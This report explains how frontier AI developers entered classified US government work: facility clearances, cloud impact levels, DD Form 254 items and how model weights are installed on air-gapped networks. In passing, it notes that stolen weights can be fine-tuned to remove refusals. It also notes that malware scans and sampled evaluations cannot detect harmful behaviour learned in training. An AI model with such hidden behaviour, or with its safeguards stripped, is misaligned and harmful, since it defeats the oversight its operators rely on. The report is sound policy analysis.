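# Frontier AI developers in classified US government work since 2024: what security rules cover and what they leave out

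## How companies are admitted to classified work

Since 2024, four American AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) have put their models on US government networks that carry classified information, which the government has formally marked because its release would damage national security. The companies also sell the same models, or close variants, to the public from ordinary commercial servers. One copy of a model can therefore be under armed guard while another is protected by the company's everyday security.

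In May 2025, for example, an OpenAI representative arrived at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, with armed security and locked metal briefcases, as Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026). The briefcases held the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, the learned numbers that make it work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by late August o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network. o3 was a commercial model rather than a special military design. OpenAI had promised "o1 or another o-series model" in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, and the o-series was then available to anyone with a paid ChatGPT account.

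### Weights, training and inference

The leading developers do not publish how many weights their models have, but the number is probably in the hundreds of billions or more. The code that runs a model is short by comparison, and nearly everything the model can do depends on the values of its weights.

Training sets the values of a model's weights, which start as random numbers. The developer feeds in a passage of text, has the model predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of specialized chips repeat this for weeks or months over a large share of the world's written text. Keating describes weights as the parameters a system uses to process training data, which is a little misleading because the weights are the result of that processing. They can be moved without the training data or the chips, so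 the product of a very expensive computation is small enough to carry in hand luggage.

Fine-tuning continues training from finished weights, using a smaller, more specific body of data. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse certain requests or handle a specialist subject. It produces a second set of weights and leaves the original set unchanged.

Inference is the running of a finished model. The computer turns a user's question into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces the answer a fragment at a time. The weights do not change during this process, so a model on a classified network does not learn from the questions it answers, although the operator may keep a log of them. Inference also needs nothing from the developer once the operator has the weights. Los Alamos relies on this because its computers form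 a closed system with no internet connection.

Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's controls. Ordinary customers never receive the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can filter those requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. After a theft, the developer still has the original and may not notice that a copy was taken, and it cannot delete or alter the copy on someone else's computer. Changing passwords afterward can only stop later thefts. Releasing a newer model doesn't affect the stolen one, and whoever holds it can fine-tune away its refusals and share more copies. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. A stolen model loses its advantage as better ones appear, and running a large one takes expensive hardware, but it remains as capable as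 it was on the day of the theft.

### Classified and controlled information

The government grades classified information by the harm its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Under Executive Order 13526, which has governed the system since 2009, the Confidential level covers damage to national security, Secret covers serious damage, and Top Secret covers exceptionally grave damage. Only an official with the necessary authority can classify information, and the legal limits on that decision matter a good deal for commercial model weights.

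A personal clearance at one of these levels makes someone eligible to see classified information but doesn't entitle them to any of it. Whoever holds a document must also decide that the person needs it for official work, a condition called need to know. Intelligence agencies further restrict material that could expose their sources and methods, called sensitive compartmented information. They divide it into compartments, admit people to each one separately, and keep the material in specially accredited rooms, or SCIFs. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance may therefore see very little of the government's Top Secret information.

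Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is handled under a separate system from classified information. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA) rulebook for cloud companies, defines CUI as information that the federal government creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. Technical drawings and personnel records are common examples. The definition excludes classified information, as well as information that a private body keeps in its own systems and that did not come from an executive agency or someone acting for one. Under this definition, weights that a developer trains for its own business and stores on its own servers are not CUI, but records that an agency gives it for a contract may well be.

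### From sponsor to contract

The main rule for companies is the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its section *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets out the conditions of entry.

A company cannot apply for a facility clearance itself. A government agency or a contractor that already holds a clearance must sponsor it, and can do so as early as the bidding stage if bidders need to see classified material. An AI developer therefore needs a customer or an established partner before the process can begin. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles these cases for the Defense Department, receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 sponsorship packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete, according to the job-board guide *Getting a Facility Clearance*.

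The company next needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that it may access classified information up to a stated level. The company must be organized under US law, be located in the United States, and have a record of lawful conduct. It also must not be under foreign ownership or influence to a degree the government finds unacceptable. DCSA may grant interim eligibility while the full investigation continues, and an agency can request a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract.

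A facility clearance is a judgment about a company more than about its buildings. The government approves storage of classified material separately, so a developer can hold a clearance and send its engineers to work at a government site without having a room of its own that meets the standard for storing classified documents.

Personal clearances come next, although the two steps overlap. Three officials must hold them before the company can be cleared: the senior manager, the facility security officer and the official in charge of the insider threat program. Other provisions in Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations require the senior manager's clearance to match the company's level. The company may propose other employees for clearance, such as the engineers who would install a model, while it is still negotiating, but they cannot see classified information until both their own clearances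 and the company's are granted.

The agency then attaches a DD Form 254 to each contract, specifying the job's security requirements and the clearance it calls for, as the Cooley GO law firm primer *Facility Security Clearance Basics* explains. DCSA also uses the form earlier in the process, as evidence that the company needs access at all. This creates a loop for newcomers. According to DISA's guide, a cloud provider cannot get approval to host Secret data before it has a contract, because the contract generates the form, the form opens the way to a facility clearance, and the approval depends on that clearance. The only exception is a provider whose service already sits in a cleared facility under an earlier contract. Working through such a provider is an obvious shortcut for a young AI company.

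The shortcut does not exempt a prime contractor from holding a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if the subcontractors do all the classified work. Companies may not use a clearance in advertising, so an AI developer's publicity is a poor guide to whether it has one. When a clearance ends, the company must return the classified material it holds or dispose of it as instructed. This duty covers the government's secrets, so a developer that leaves classified work keeps its own models.

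### Impact levels and authority to operate

Computer systems need approval separate from the company's clearance. The Defense Department grades cloud services by impact level, which reflects how sensitive the data is and how much harm would follow if it leaked, were corrupted or became unavailable. The January 2025 guide has four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. Each builds on FedRAMP, the government-wide program for assessing the security of cloud services.

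| Impact level | Information | Security baseline | Who uses the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data, and unclassified data that is not CUI | FedRAMP Moderate | Any customer, over the internet |
| IL4 | CUI and other unclassified mission data | FedRAMP Moderate plus Defense Department controls | Mainly government bodies and contractors supporting them |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High plus Defense Department controls | Federal agencies and contractors working for them |
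| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | FedRAMP High plus controls for classified systems | Federal agencies and contractors, on dedicated infrastructure |

Contractors can use IL4 and IL5 clouds, but DISA says this is primarily for carrying out the contract. DISA does not extend the levels to a contractor's internal corporate cloud, where a developer would ordinarily keep the weights of its commercial models.

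IL6 requires the most separation between government and commercial systems. The infrastructure must be dedicated to government use, separate from the provider's other systems, and housed in facilities approved for classified processing. Users reach it through the Secret network, SIPRNet, or another approved circuit. Yet DISA expects the IL6 service to be an "exact or close copy" of what the provider sells commercially. This is a sensible way for the department to use commercial technology without connecting to commercial systems, but it secures only the government's copy and leaves the original with whatever protection the provider gives it.

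In the first of two approval steps, DISA grants a provisional authorization, which is a finding that a cloud service is secure enough to host data at a given level. The authorization covers only that service, not the company's other products. A software company that runs its product on another firm's approved cloud inherits that cloud's security controls but still has to obtain an authorization for the product itself. The same applies to an AI model offered as a service on a large provider's government cloud. At IL6, DISA and DCSA jointly check the assessment report, and DCSA handles facility clearances.

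The customer carries out the second step. If an Army office wants to use a model on an IL6 cloud for its Secret files, an Army authorizing official has to review what DISA approved, add the risks of the office's own setup and data, and sign an authority to operate. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the companion volume for customers, also calls for the customer to encrypt stored data and keep control of the keys, which makes the data harder for the provider's staff to read. The official accepts the risk to the Army's mission and information, and would not ordinarily consider the risk of the same model being stolen from the developer's commercial servers.

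A provider that builds a second instance of an approved commercial service inside a Defense Department data center also needs a new authorization. DISA uses the earlier authorization as background but makes a new decision because the hardware and location have changed.

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, said that AI companies would deploy their products on "Impact Level 6" and "Impact Level 7" (IL7) networks. Its announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, does not define IL7, and journalists interpreted the term differently. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) connected it with highly restricted data, while the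 German broadcaster DW placed both levels at the Secret classification level.

DISA's public January 2025 guides set out what an IL6 cloud must satisfy, but they do not define an IL7 or list requirements for one. They cover work only up to Secret, leave work above that level to other Defense Department policies, and note that the intelligence community has approved its own cloud services for such work. DISA removed a section on clouds beyond Level 6 in 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016). The wording may have changed since January 2025, as STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025) lists an August release of the customer requirements. Breaking Defense's reading, that IL7 is shorthand for systems above Secret,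 is the most plausible one.

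## 2024: commercial models reach classified clouds

In 2024, two commercial models reached isolated government clouds, each through an established contractor. In May, Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud for top-secret intelligence data. In November, the data-analytics company Palantir began offering Anthropic's Claude on a Secret-level system running on Amazon's cloud. Both developers also relaxed their own rules, which had excluded much military and intelligence work.

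### Changes to usage policies

A usage policy is the part of a developer's terms that lists what customers may not do with its models. Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare." OpenAI then removed the reference to military use without announcing it, as The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The new policy still barred customers from harming themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

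OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In a statement quoted by Verdict, OpenAI added that its old ban on "military" use had left the status of such projects unclear. This reasonably explains the change for work on securing open-source software, but the new wording allowed much more. Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the narrower word "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support military operations indirectly. Summarizing intelligence reports would be an example of such support.

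Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions into its contracts with selected agencies. It described these exceptions in June 2024 in *Expanding Access to Claude for Government*. The agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", which included identifying covert influence campaigns and giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic's bans on weapons design, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, Anthropic's grade for models that showed at most early signs of dangerous capabilities.

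According to the same announcement, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available in Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence community. A listing lets agencies obtain a product, but it does not show that any of them had installed Claude on a classified network by June.

Google changed its position last. In 2018 it had published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*. Google dropped the list on February 4, 2025. Its new principles promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Two senior Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, defended the revision in a blog post, writing that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune, 2025). The change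 removed an obstacle to classified work, but a year later the military still had Google's Gemini only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*.

These changes opened a market but had little to do with security, because a usage policy restricts how the customer uses a model and does not require the developer to protect the weights.

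### Microsoft's isolated GPT-4

Microsoft announced its service for intelligence agencies on May 7, 2024, and said it was the first time a major language model had run fully separated from the internet. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the model and its supporting software ran in an air-gapped cloud, meaning one not connected to the public internet. Only the US government could reach the network. CDO Magazine's *Microsoft Helps Pentagon Leverage GPT-4 in Secret Cloud, Without Internet* (2024) identified the host as Azure Government Top Secret, Microsoft's cloud for top secret information. About 10,000 people could in theory have access.

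The model was static, so it did not learn from the files users gave it. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, said this kept the model "clean". If Microsoft had trained it further on users' questions, the model's answers to one person might have revealed another's secrets, which would have undermined the need-to-know rule. Even with a static model, the host still has to control who can open the stored files and conversations.

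The project took Microsoft 18 months and included an overhaul of an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. Chappell said his team was unsure how to approach it when they started in 2022. Microsoft was therefore preparing the service for more than a year while OpenAI's policy still banned military use. Intelligence work is not always military, and it is unclear how far the ban applied to Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its tools.

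The service went live on May 2, meaning that the model was running and answering questions in its isolated cloud. The intelligence community had not yet tested and accredited it, so agencies had not approved it for use with real secrets. Three weeks later, Fortune (2024) reported that it still needed accreditation for classified networks.

This distinction helps explain two competing claims to have been first. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, which he leads, was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified government networks. That can be correct if it refers to developers, since Microsoft, not OpenAI, deployed GPT-4. Scientific American described Claude as "by public accounts" the first large language model inside classified systems. This broader claim is harder to accept, because Microsoft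 had GPT-4 running on a top-secret cloud six months before Palantir announced its Claude service, even if approval for operational use came later.

### Claude on Palantir's Secret system

Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on November 7, 2024. It gave US intelligence and defense agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which Anthropic also sold commercially. Claude had become available earlier that month in Palantir's AI Platform, which connects AI models to an organization's own data. The companies listed uses such as finding patterns in large amounts of data, reviewing documents and helping officials make decisions under time pressure. The only performance figures they gave came from an American insurer that had used the platform to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

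AWS supplied the service's underlying cloud, and Amazon SageMaker, a service for building and running machine-learning models, made Claude available on it. Palantir's platform provided the user interface and connected the model to users' files. The companies said they hosted the service in "Palantir's Impact Level 6 (IL6) accredited environment, supported by AWS". IL6 covers information classified up to Secret, so the announcement did not establish that Claude was available for Top Secret work.

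The companies described SageMaker and Palantir's environment as "accredited" but did not claim an accreditation for Claude itself. The product DISA authorized may have been Palantir's platform, with Claude as one component, but the announcement does not make this clear.

Anthropic did not sign a direct agreement with the Defense Department's AI office until 2025, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the government. Until then, it depended on contractors to bring Claude into the department's classified systems. Those contractors accepted Anthropic's usage policy, so the policy's restrictions reached the military through a supplier's contract.

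Anthropic also had a model in a Top Secret environment in 2024, but for an evaluation rather than as a service to users. According to the complaint, the company was the first frontier developer to evaluate a model at that level with the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories.

### Why contractors came first

Amazon's advantage began in 2013, when it formed a partnership with the intelligence community that led agencies to store classified material in its cloud. It then built secure computing centers and beat rivals for contracts to house secret and top-secret data, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) recounts. In 2023 and 2024 it invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. An unnamed person familiar with the companies' relationship told the newspaper that it helped Anthropic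 get into military systems. Amazon declined to comment.

A developer entering classified work alone would have needed a sponsor, cleared staff, approved buildings and authorized computer systems. Anthropic eventually obtained a Top Secret facility clearance, but the vetting took 18 months, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Working through Palantir and Amazon let the company supply a model without first building a classified cloud.

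The order of Claude's approvals shows how much this helped. Claude was running in Palantir's Secret environment by November 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government authorized Claude for less restricted workloads at IL4 and IL5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information, only in June 2025, seven months later.

Contractors also brought customers. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) observed that companies already familiar with the government's complex contracting requirements had an advantage. Palantir's existing software was another advantage. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of programs the department already used. A model without access to an agency's files would have been much less useful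 to an analyst.

Even Microsoft, which already had a top-secret cloud, needed 18 months to prepare GPT-4 for it. Its existing approvals meant it didn't have to start from nothing, but the model still had to work offline and the government still had to be persuaded to accept it.

### Installing a model on an isolated cloud

The district court's order contains the most detailed account of how Claude reaches a classified system, though it describes Anthropic's deployments in general rather than the first installation in 2024. The court ruled in August 2026 on the government's attempt to exclude Anthropic as a security risk, and relied largely on statements from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. The order did not end the legal dispute, because a federal appeals court sided with the government in a parallel case the following month, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's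 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

To export a model, the developer starts by copying the weights into files. It must also supply the tokenizer, which divides text into pieces the model can process, and the settings that describe the model's structure. The court found that Anthropic's part in a deployment is "limited to providing the model" to the Defense Department or its main contractor, but did not discuss whether Anthropic encrypts the files or what checks it makes before handing them over.

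**Transfer and scanning.** The order covers delivery and then testing, but not how the files cross into the isolated network. Microsoft's account of its GPT-4 service and the Palantir announcement don't describe this step either. In general, an operator can carry encrypted drives into the building, as OpenAI's representative did at Los Alamos in 2025, or send the files through a guarded connection that inspects them and controls what may pass. The receiving side would normally scan them for malicious software. The scan might find a harmful program hidden in a file, but not harmful behavior the model learned in training, because that behavior is spread across the same numbers as the rest of the model's abilities.

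The host next loads the weights onto approved computers and starts the software that runs the model. For Claude in 2024, this happened in Palantir's environment on AWS. The companies did not disclose which of their employees installed the files. Commercial software often needs changes at this stage because it is designed to run with an internet connection. TrueFoundry's *Air-Gapped AI*, a vendor's general guide, cites vLLM, a widely used program for running models, which by default contacts the Hugging Face website for tokenizer files. On an air-gapped network, the operator has to supply such files locally and turn off automatic updates.

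Cloud providers and the Defense Department test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real work, compare its answers with those of other models and of people, and run security tests. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this evaluation, although it responds to the department's feedback. This gives the department an independent check, but testers can try only a sample of possible prompts, so a model could pass and still behave badly in a situation nobody had tried.

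The agency's authorizing official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The intelligence community still had to make the equivalent decision about Microsoft's top-secret service after Microsoft had loaded GPT-4 and the model was answering questions. A model can therefore run on an isolated network before it has permission to handle that network's secrets.

In the last step, the agency and its contractor give approved people access to the model. The first users of Claude reached it through Palantir's platform, where they could apply it to their own data. They did not need an Anthropic account, and their questions did not have to leave the classified network.

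Replacing a model means repeating much of this process. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a new model rather than patch the existing one like ordinary software, and the host then installs the new model in its place. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court that both the government and its cloud provider must approve such a change. The technical exchange can be quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Security reviews take far longer, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office on Pentagon systems could take months.

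### Access to prompts and weights

Anthropic cannot read the prompts that Defense Department users send to Claude, according to the district court. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic later made for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see those scores either. The company therefore has no technical means of enforcing its contractual restrictions on military use.

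Some people close to the matter have disagreed about how much Anthropic knows about the Pentagon's use of Claude. One source told Axios in February 2026 that the company had visibility into that use and was confident that users followed its policies. Another doubted that Anthropic could see enough to judge every use. The court's finding is better evidence about direct access, because neither side disputed it. Anthropic might still learn something from its contractors or from conversations with officials, which could explain the first source's confidence.

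Much less is publicly known about access by Palantir and Amazon. Customer-held encryption keys protect stored conversations, but the computer must process prompts in readable form, so cleared administrators with enough control over the running system might be able to see those prompts. Neither the Palantir announcement nor the court's order specifies which administrators have that control, or whether they can read stored conversations.

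The developer also does not control the infrastructure that stores the delivered weights. Claude's weights were in Palantir's environment on Amazon's cloud in 2024, and GPT-4's were in Microsoft's isolated cloud. The court found that once the host has installed the weights, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The companies have not explained which of the host's employees could copy the weights, or whether the government may keep them when a contract ends.

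## What a facility clearance covers at an AI company

In late November 2024, three weeks after announcing its partnership with Palantir, Anthropic was advertising for a facility security officer. By August 2025, OpenAI was looking for a head of industrial security, the usual name for protecting classified information in private hands. Job postings are the best public evidence of how the developers built their own security programs, because the Code of Federal Regulations bans companies from promoting a clearance but makes an exception for job postings. The postings describe the work a company wanted done, but don't prove that it filled the job or that the government approved its rooms for classified work.

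### The developers' security teams

In its *Facility Security Officer (FSO)* posting, Anthropic linked the job to its work with government agencies on testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon may require comparing its answers with classified facts, so this work could require clearances even if no agency used Claude for anything else. The officer would help design SCIFs, account for classified documents, authorize couriers and keep the DD Form 254 records. Anthropic offered $340,000 to $400,000 a year and wanted 20 to 25 years of experience in cybersecurity or government security. When it listed the job again in about March 2025, it asked for 10 years.

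In February 2025 Anthropic also advertised for a *Head of Public Sector Security* to build a team and guide the clearance process. DCSA was probably well into its 18-month vetting of the company by then. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, DCSA granted the clearance before the government moved against Anthropic in late February 2026, so the vetting must have started by about August 2024.

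Anthropic's Industrial Security team was still very small in August 2026. The company's *Personnel Security Management Specialist* posting described the job as the team's second hire "since the program's inception" and listed the team's responsibilities as the company's facility clearances, personnel clearances and DD Form 254s. The specialist would add people to classified contracts and remove them, brief them on their duties, and collect their reports of foreign travel and foreign contacts.

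A different team at Anthropic handles approvals for computer systems. The January 2026 posting for a *Security GRC Specialist, Public Sector* covers FedRAMP and the Defense Department's IL4 to IL6 authorizations. Neither posting lists protecting the commercial weights as a duty.

OpenAI planned on a larger scale. Its *Head of Industrial Security* (2025) posting described a program in San Francisco, Washington and New York with "multiple SCIFs." In 2026 its careers site advertised more specialized jobs. The *Personnel Security Specialist* would manage a "high-volume operational queue" of clearance checks, visit requests and paperwork for accounts on SIPRNet, the Secret network. The *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC* would support classified facilities and help with their construction and accreditation, which suggests that OpenAI was still adding facilities. The Washington job requires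 a polygraph, while the *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* posting for San Francisco requires only a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence.

### What the clearance attaches to

The formal name for a facility clearance, "entity eligibility determination," is more accurate because the clearance attaches to a legal entity, such as a corporation. If a company has several offices, its home office must hold a clearance at least as high as any other office's. The government decides separately whether each branch that needs access is eligible, so a developer cleared at its San Francisco headquarters would need another determination before starting classified work at a New York branch.

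The clearance also has a level. A Top Secret clearance covers Secret and Confidential work as well, but not compartmented intelligence.

Besides the three officials who must hold personal clearances, the company must list anyone else who has a majority stake in it or authority over its management or classified contracts. eCFR's *Procedures*, the section of NISPOM on companies' duties, allows the government either to require these people to hold clearances or to let the board formally exclude them. A developer's research chief could therefore go without a clearance if the board affirmed that this person did not need classified information and could not harm the company's classified work. Other employees need clearances only if their jobs require access to classified information, and the need-to-know rule still applies to them.

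A cleared company must protect all classified information it holds or has access to, wherever its employees use it. Employees at a government site follow the host's procedures. An engineer who helps install a model on an agency's computers therefore has duties under the clearance, even if the company stores no classified information at its own facilities.

The company needs separate approval to store classified material on its own premises. To get it, the company must show a "classified information safeguarding capability", which in practice means suitable rooms or containers, locks, alarms and procedures. If it processes classified information there, it must also appoint a cleared manager for the security of the computers it uses. A SCIF needs its own accreditation from the intelligence side of government.

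DCSA periodically inspects cleared companies, sometimes without notice. Its inspectors can examine "all areas and receptacles" under the company's control, including containers not approved for classified material. In principle, they could examine a room full of training hardware, but the purpose of the review is to verify that the company is protecting classified information and following NISPOM. Compliance with CUI rules is also outside NISPOM, although DCSA may check it during the same visit if a classified contract includes CUI and DCSA has told the company what standard it will apply.

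It is unclear whether a developer could lose its clearance for guarding its commercial weights badly. The government may revoke a clearance if a company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information or comply with NISPOM, and the theft of an unclassified model doesn't obviously meet either test. The company must also not pose an "unacceptable risk to national security interests" in the government's judgment, and an official could invoke this broader condition after a serious theft. But NISPOM's eligibility conditions set no standard for the security of commercial weights, so a developer would not know in advance what it had to do. As a milder sanction, the government can invalidate a clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the customer agrees.

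### Cleared subsidiaries and excluded parents

A developer can put its classified work in a subsidiary. The government normally has to clear the parent first, but if the subsidiary does all the classified work, the government may instead exclude the parent from access to classified information, under a federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. The subsidiary's board must then pass a resolution, using the wording in the eCFR, affirming that the parent "will not require, will not have" access to the classified information disclosed to the subsidiary and is not in a position to harm the subsidiary's performance of classified contracts.

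This arrangement could suit an AI developer because the parent can give the subsidiary a model without receiving anything classified in return. The parent trains the model, and cleared employees of the subsidiary take a copy to the customer. However, the parent's researchers get poorer feedback, because if the model fails on a classified question, the subsidiary can give them only an unclassified account of what went wrong.

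The second part of the resolution is harder for an AI company to satisfy. A parent that trains the model also decides how it behaves and when to replace it, which could affect how the subsidiary performs a contract. The government decides whether that influence is acceptable, and it must consider all relevant information about the risk even when it excludes the parent.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which company in a corporate group holds a clearance. OpenAI has a separate legal entity for government business, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. Its job postings mention "OpenAI Public Sector" projects but do not give the entity's clearance status. The advertised jobs are in the Corporate Security team, which protects all OpenAI employees. This might suggest that the parent holds the clearance, but a parent and subsidiary in the same building may share security services if the government approves a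 written agreement. Google sells to US public bodies through Google Public Sector, a division it launched in 2022. This could be a similar arrangement, but the division's existence does not establish which Google entity DCSA has cleared.

xAI became part of a company with long experience of national security work. SpaceX acquired it in a deal on February 2, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). In 2025 SpaceX had launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the government's national security launch program, as Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reported. Its amended prospectus, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, disclosed that some government contracts require it to maintain facility clearances and cleared employees, but did not connect those clearances with the AI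 business.

SpaceX's acquisition of xAI would not by itself have given xAI a facility clearance. If xAI remains a separate subsidiary, the government has to process it for a clearance separately from SpaceX. If SpaceX has absorbed xAI's staff into an entity that already holds a clearance, those employees still need personal clearances and a reason to see the classified information. SpaceX warned investors that attackers might compromise its model weights, which it listed with source code as valuable intellectual property.

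### What a DD Form 254 can require

DD Form 254, which sets a contract's security terms, applies only if the contract requires access to classified information. A developer may need neither the form nor a clearance if it gives unclassified model weights to a cleared contractor and has no access to the system where they are installed. Anthropic was probably in this position when Palantir began offering Claude in 2024.

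The form has 18 items. The table follows the Department of Defense's *Instructions for Completing DD Form 254* (2018), and the right-hand column shows how the instructions apply to an AI developer.

| Item | What the form records | What it could mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Clearance level the work requires | A company with a Secret clearance needs a sponsor for an upgrade before Top Secret work |
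| 1b | Highest level of material the company will store at its own site | "None" if staff see secrets only at a government or partner site |
| 2 | Contract, subcontract or solicitation number | Different contracts can impose different duties on the same company |
| 3 | Whether the form is original, revised or final | The agency revises it if the security requirements or the company's location change |
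| 4 | Whether the contract follows an earlier one | The company may carry classified test results over to the new contract |
| 5 | Permission to keep material after the contract | Keeping test results for more than two years needs the agency's approval |
| 6 | The contractor's name, address and DCSA office | Identifies whether a parent or a subsidiary has the duties |
| 7 | Subcontractors | A developer working under a cloud or data company gets a separate form |
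| 8 | Every site where people will use classified information | Classified work cannot move to an unlisted office or data center |
| 9 | An unclassified description of the work | "Model evaluation", for instance, without a secret project name |
| 10 | Kinds of sensitive information involved | Nuclear weapons data for risk testing, or compartmented intelligence |
| 11 | How and where the company will handle it | Determines whether the developer needs classified rooms and computers |
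| 12 | The office that approves public statements | A paper on the model's performance under the contract may need approval |
| 13 | Detailed security guidance | Explains which prompts or results staff must treat as classified |
| 14 | Requirements beyond NISPOM | Extra protections, at a negotiated cost |
| 15 | Inspectors other than DCSA | An intelligence agency may oversee the developer's SCIF |
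| 16–18 | Contracting office, certifying official and distribution list | Gives the developer's security officer someone to ask |

Item 10 has a box for each kind of information with special rules. One is for Restricted Data, a legal category for nuclear weapons information, and another is for the most sensitive details of weapon design. A developer testing whether its model can provide too much information about nuclear weapons could need access to either, which would require final rather than interim clearances. Other boxes cover compartmented and other intelligence, information from NATO and foreign governments, and communications security, which includes encryption equipment and keys. Special access programs, which protect particularly sensitive projects, add requirements beyond NISPOM and sometimes remove DCSA's oversight altogether.

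The agency marks the CUI box only when the contract also requires classified access, and the agency itself must use item 13 to provide instructions for protecting CUI.

Item 11 largely determines how much of a developer's own premises the rules affect. If the agency marks box 11a, employees use classified information only at a government site or another contractor's facility. The developer then stores nothing classified and needs no classified computers. This arrangement would suit a developer whose engineers only install models.

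Box 11b allows a company to receive and store classified documents for reference. Box 11c also allows it to produce classified material, such as a report on how a model answered secret questions. An agency using box 11c can require the developer to connect to SIPRNet, to the Top Secret network JWICS or to a classified cloud, with the details in item 13. Under the department's suggested wording, the government owns all classified information that the company receives or generates. Box 11d covers classified hardware, which for an AI company might be a server with secret data on its disks.

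Workers may need clearances even if their jobs do not require classified information. Box 11e covers services such as maintenance and cleaning, where a worker might unavoidably see a classified screen or overhear a classified conversation. It could also cover an AI company repairing servers in an agency's machine room.

The other boxes in item 11 impose more specialized duties. Box 11i covers TEMPEST, which keeps eavesdroppers from reconstructing information from stray electronic signals. The department warns that TEMPEST protection can be very expensive and that contractors inside the United States generally don't need it, but OpenAI's 2025 posting included TEMPEST standards for its secure rooms. Box 11j requires operations security, which protects clues to a secret operation as well as the secrets themselves. An agency might use it to restrict who at the developer knows when a model update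 will arrive. The remaining boxes cover work abroad, use of the Defense Department's technical library, accounts for encryption material, military couriers, CUI and any requirements the standard choices omit.

Item 12 is unusual because it also applies to unclassified information. A company needs government approval before it publishes anything about the contract, with some exceptions in NISPOM. A developer that normally publishes safety tests might have to leave out results from classified work, even if those results are unclassified. The restriction also makes developers unlikely to publish their own DD Form 254s, so outsiders have little chance of checking which boxes an agency marked.

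Item 14 is the most natural place on the form for an agency to demand better security for a developer's commercial weights. But the department tells agencies to add only necessary requirements because they cost money, and a prime contractor needs the agency's approval before imposing extra ones on a subcontractor. An official might also reasonably doubt that a form for protecting classified information should govern a commercial data center. An agency that wanted such protection would have to write the requirement itself and negotiate who pays for it.

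### An illustrative company

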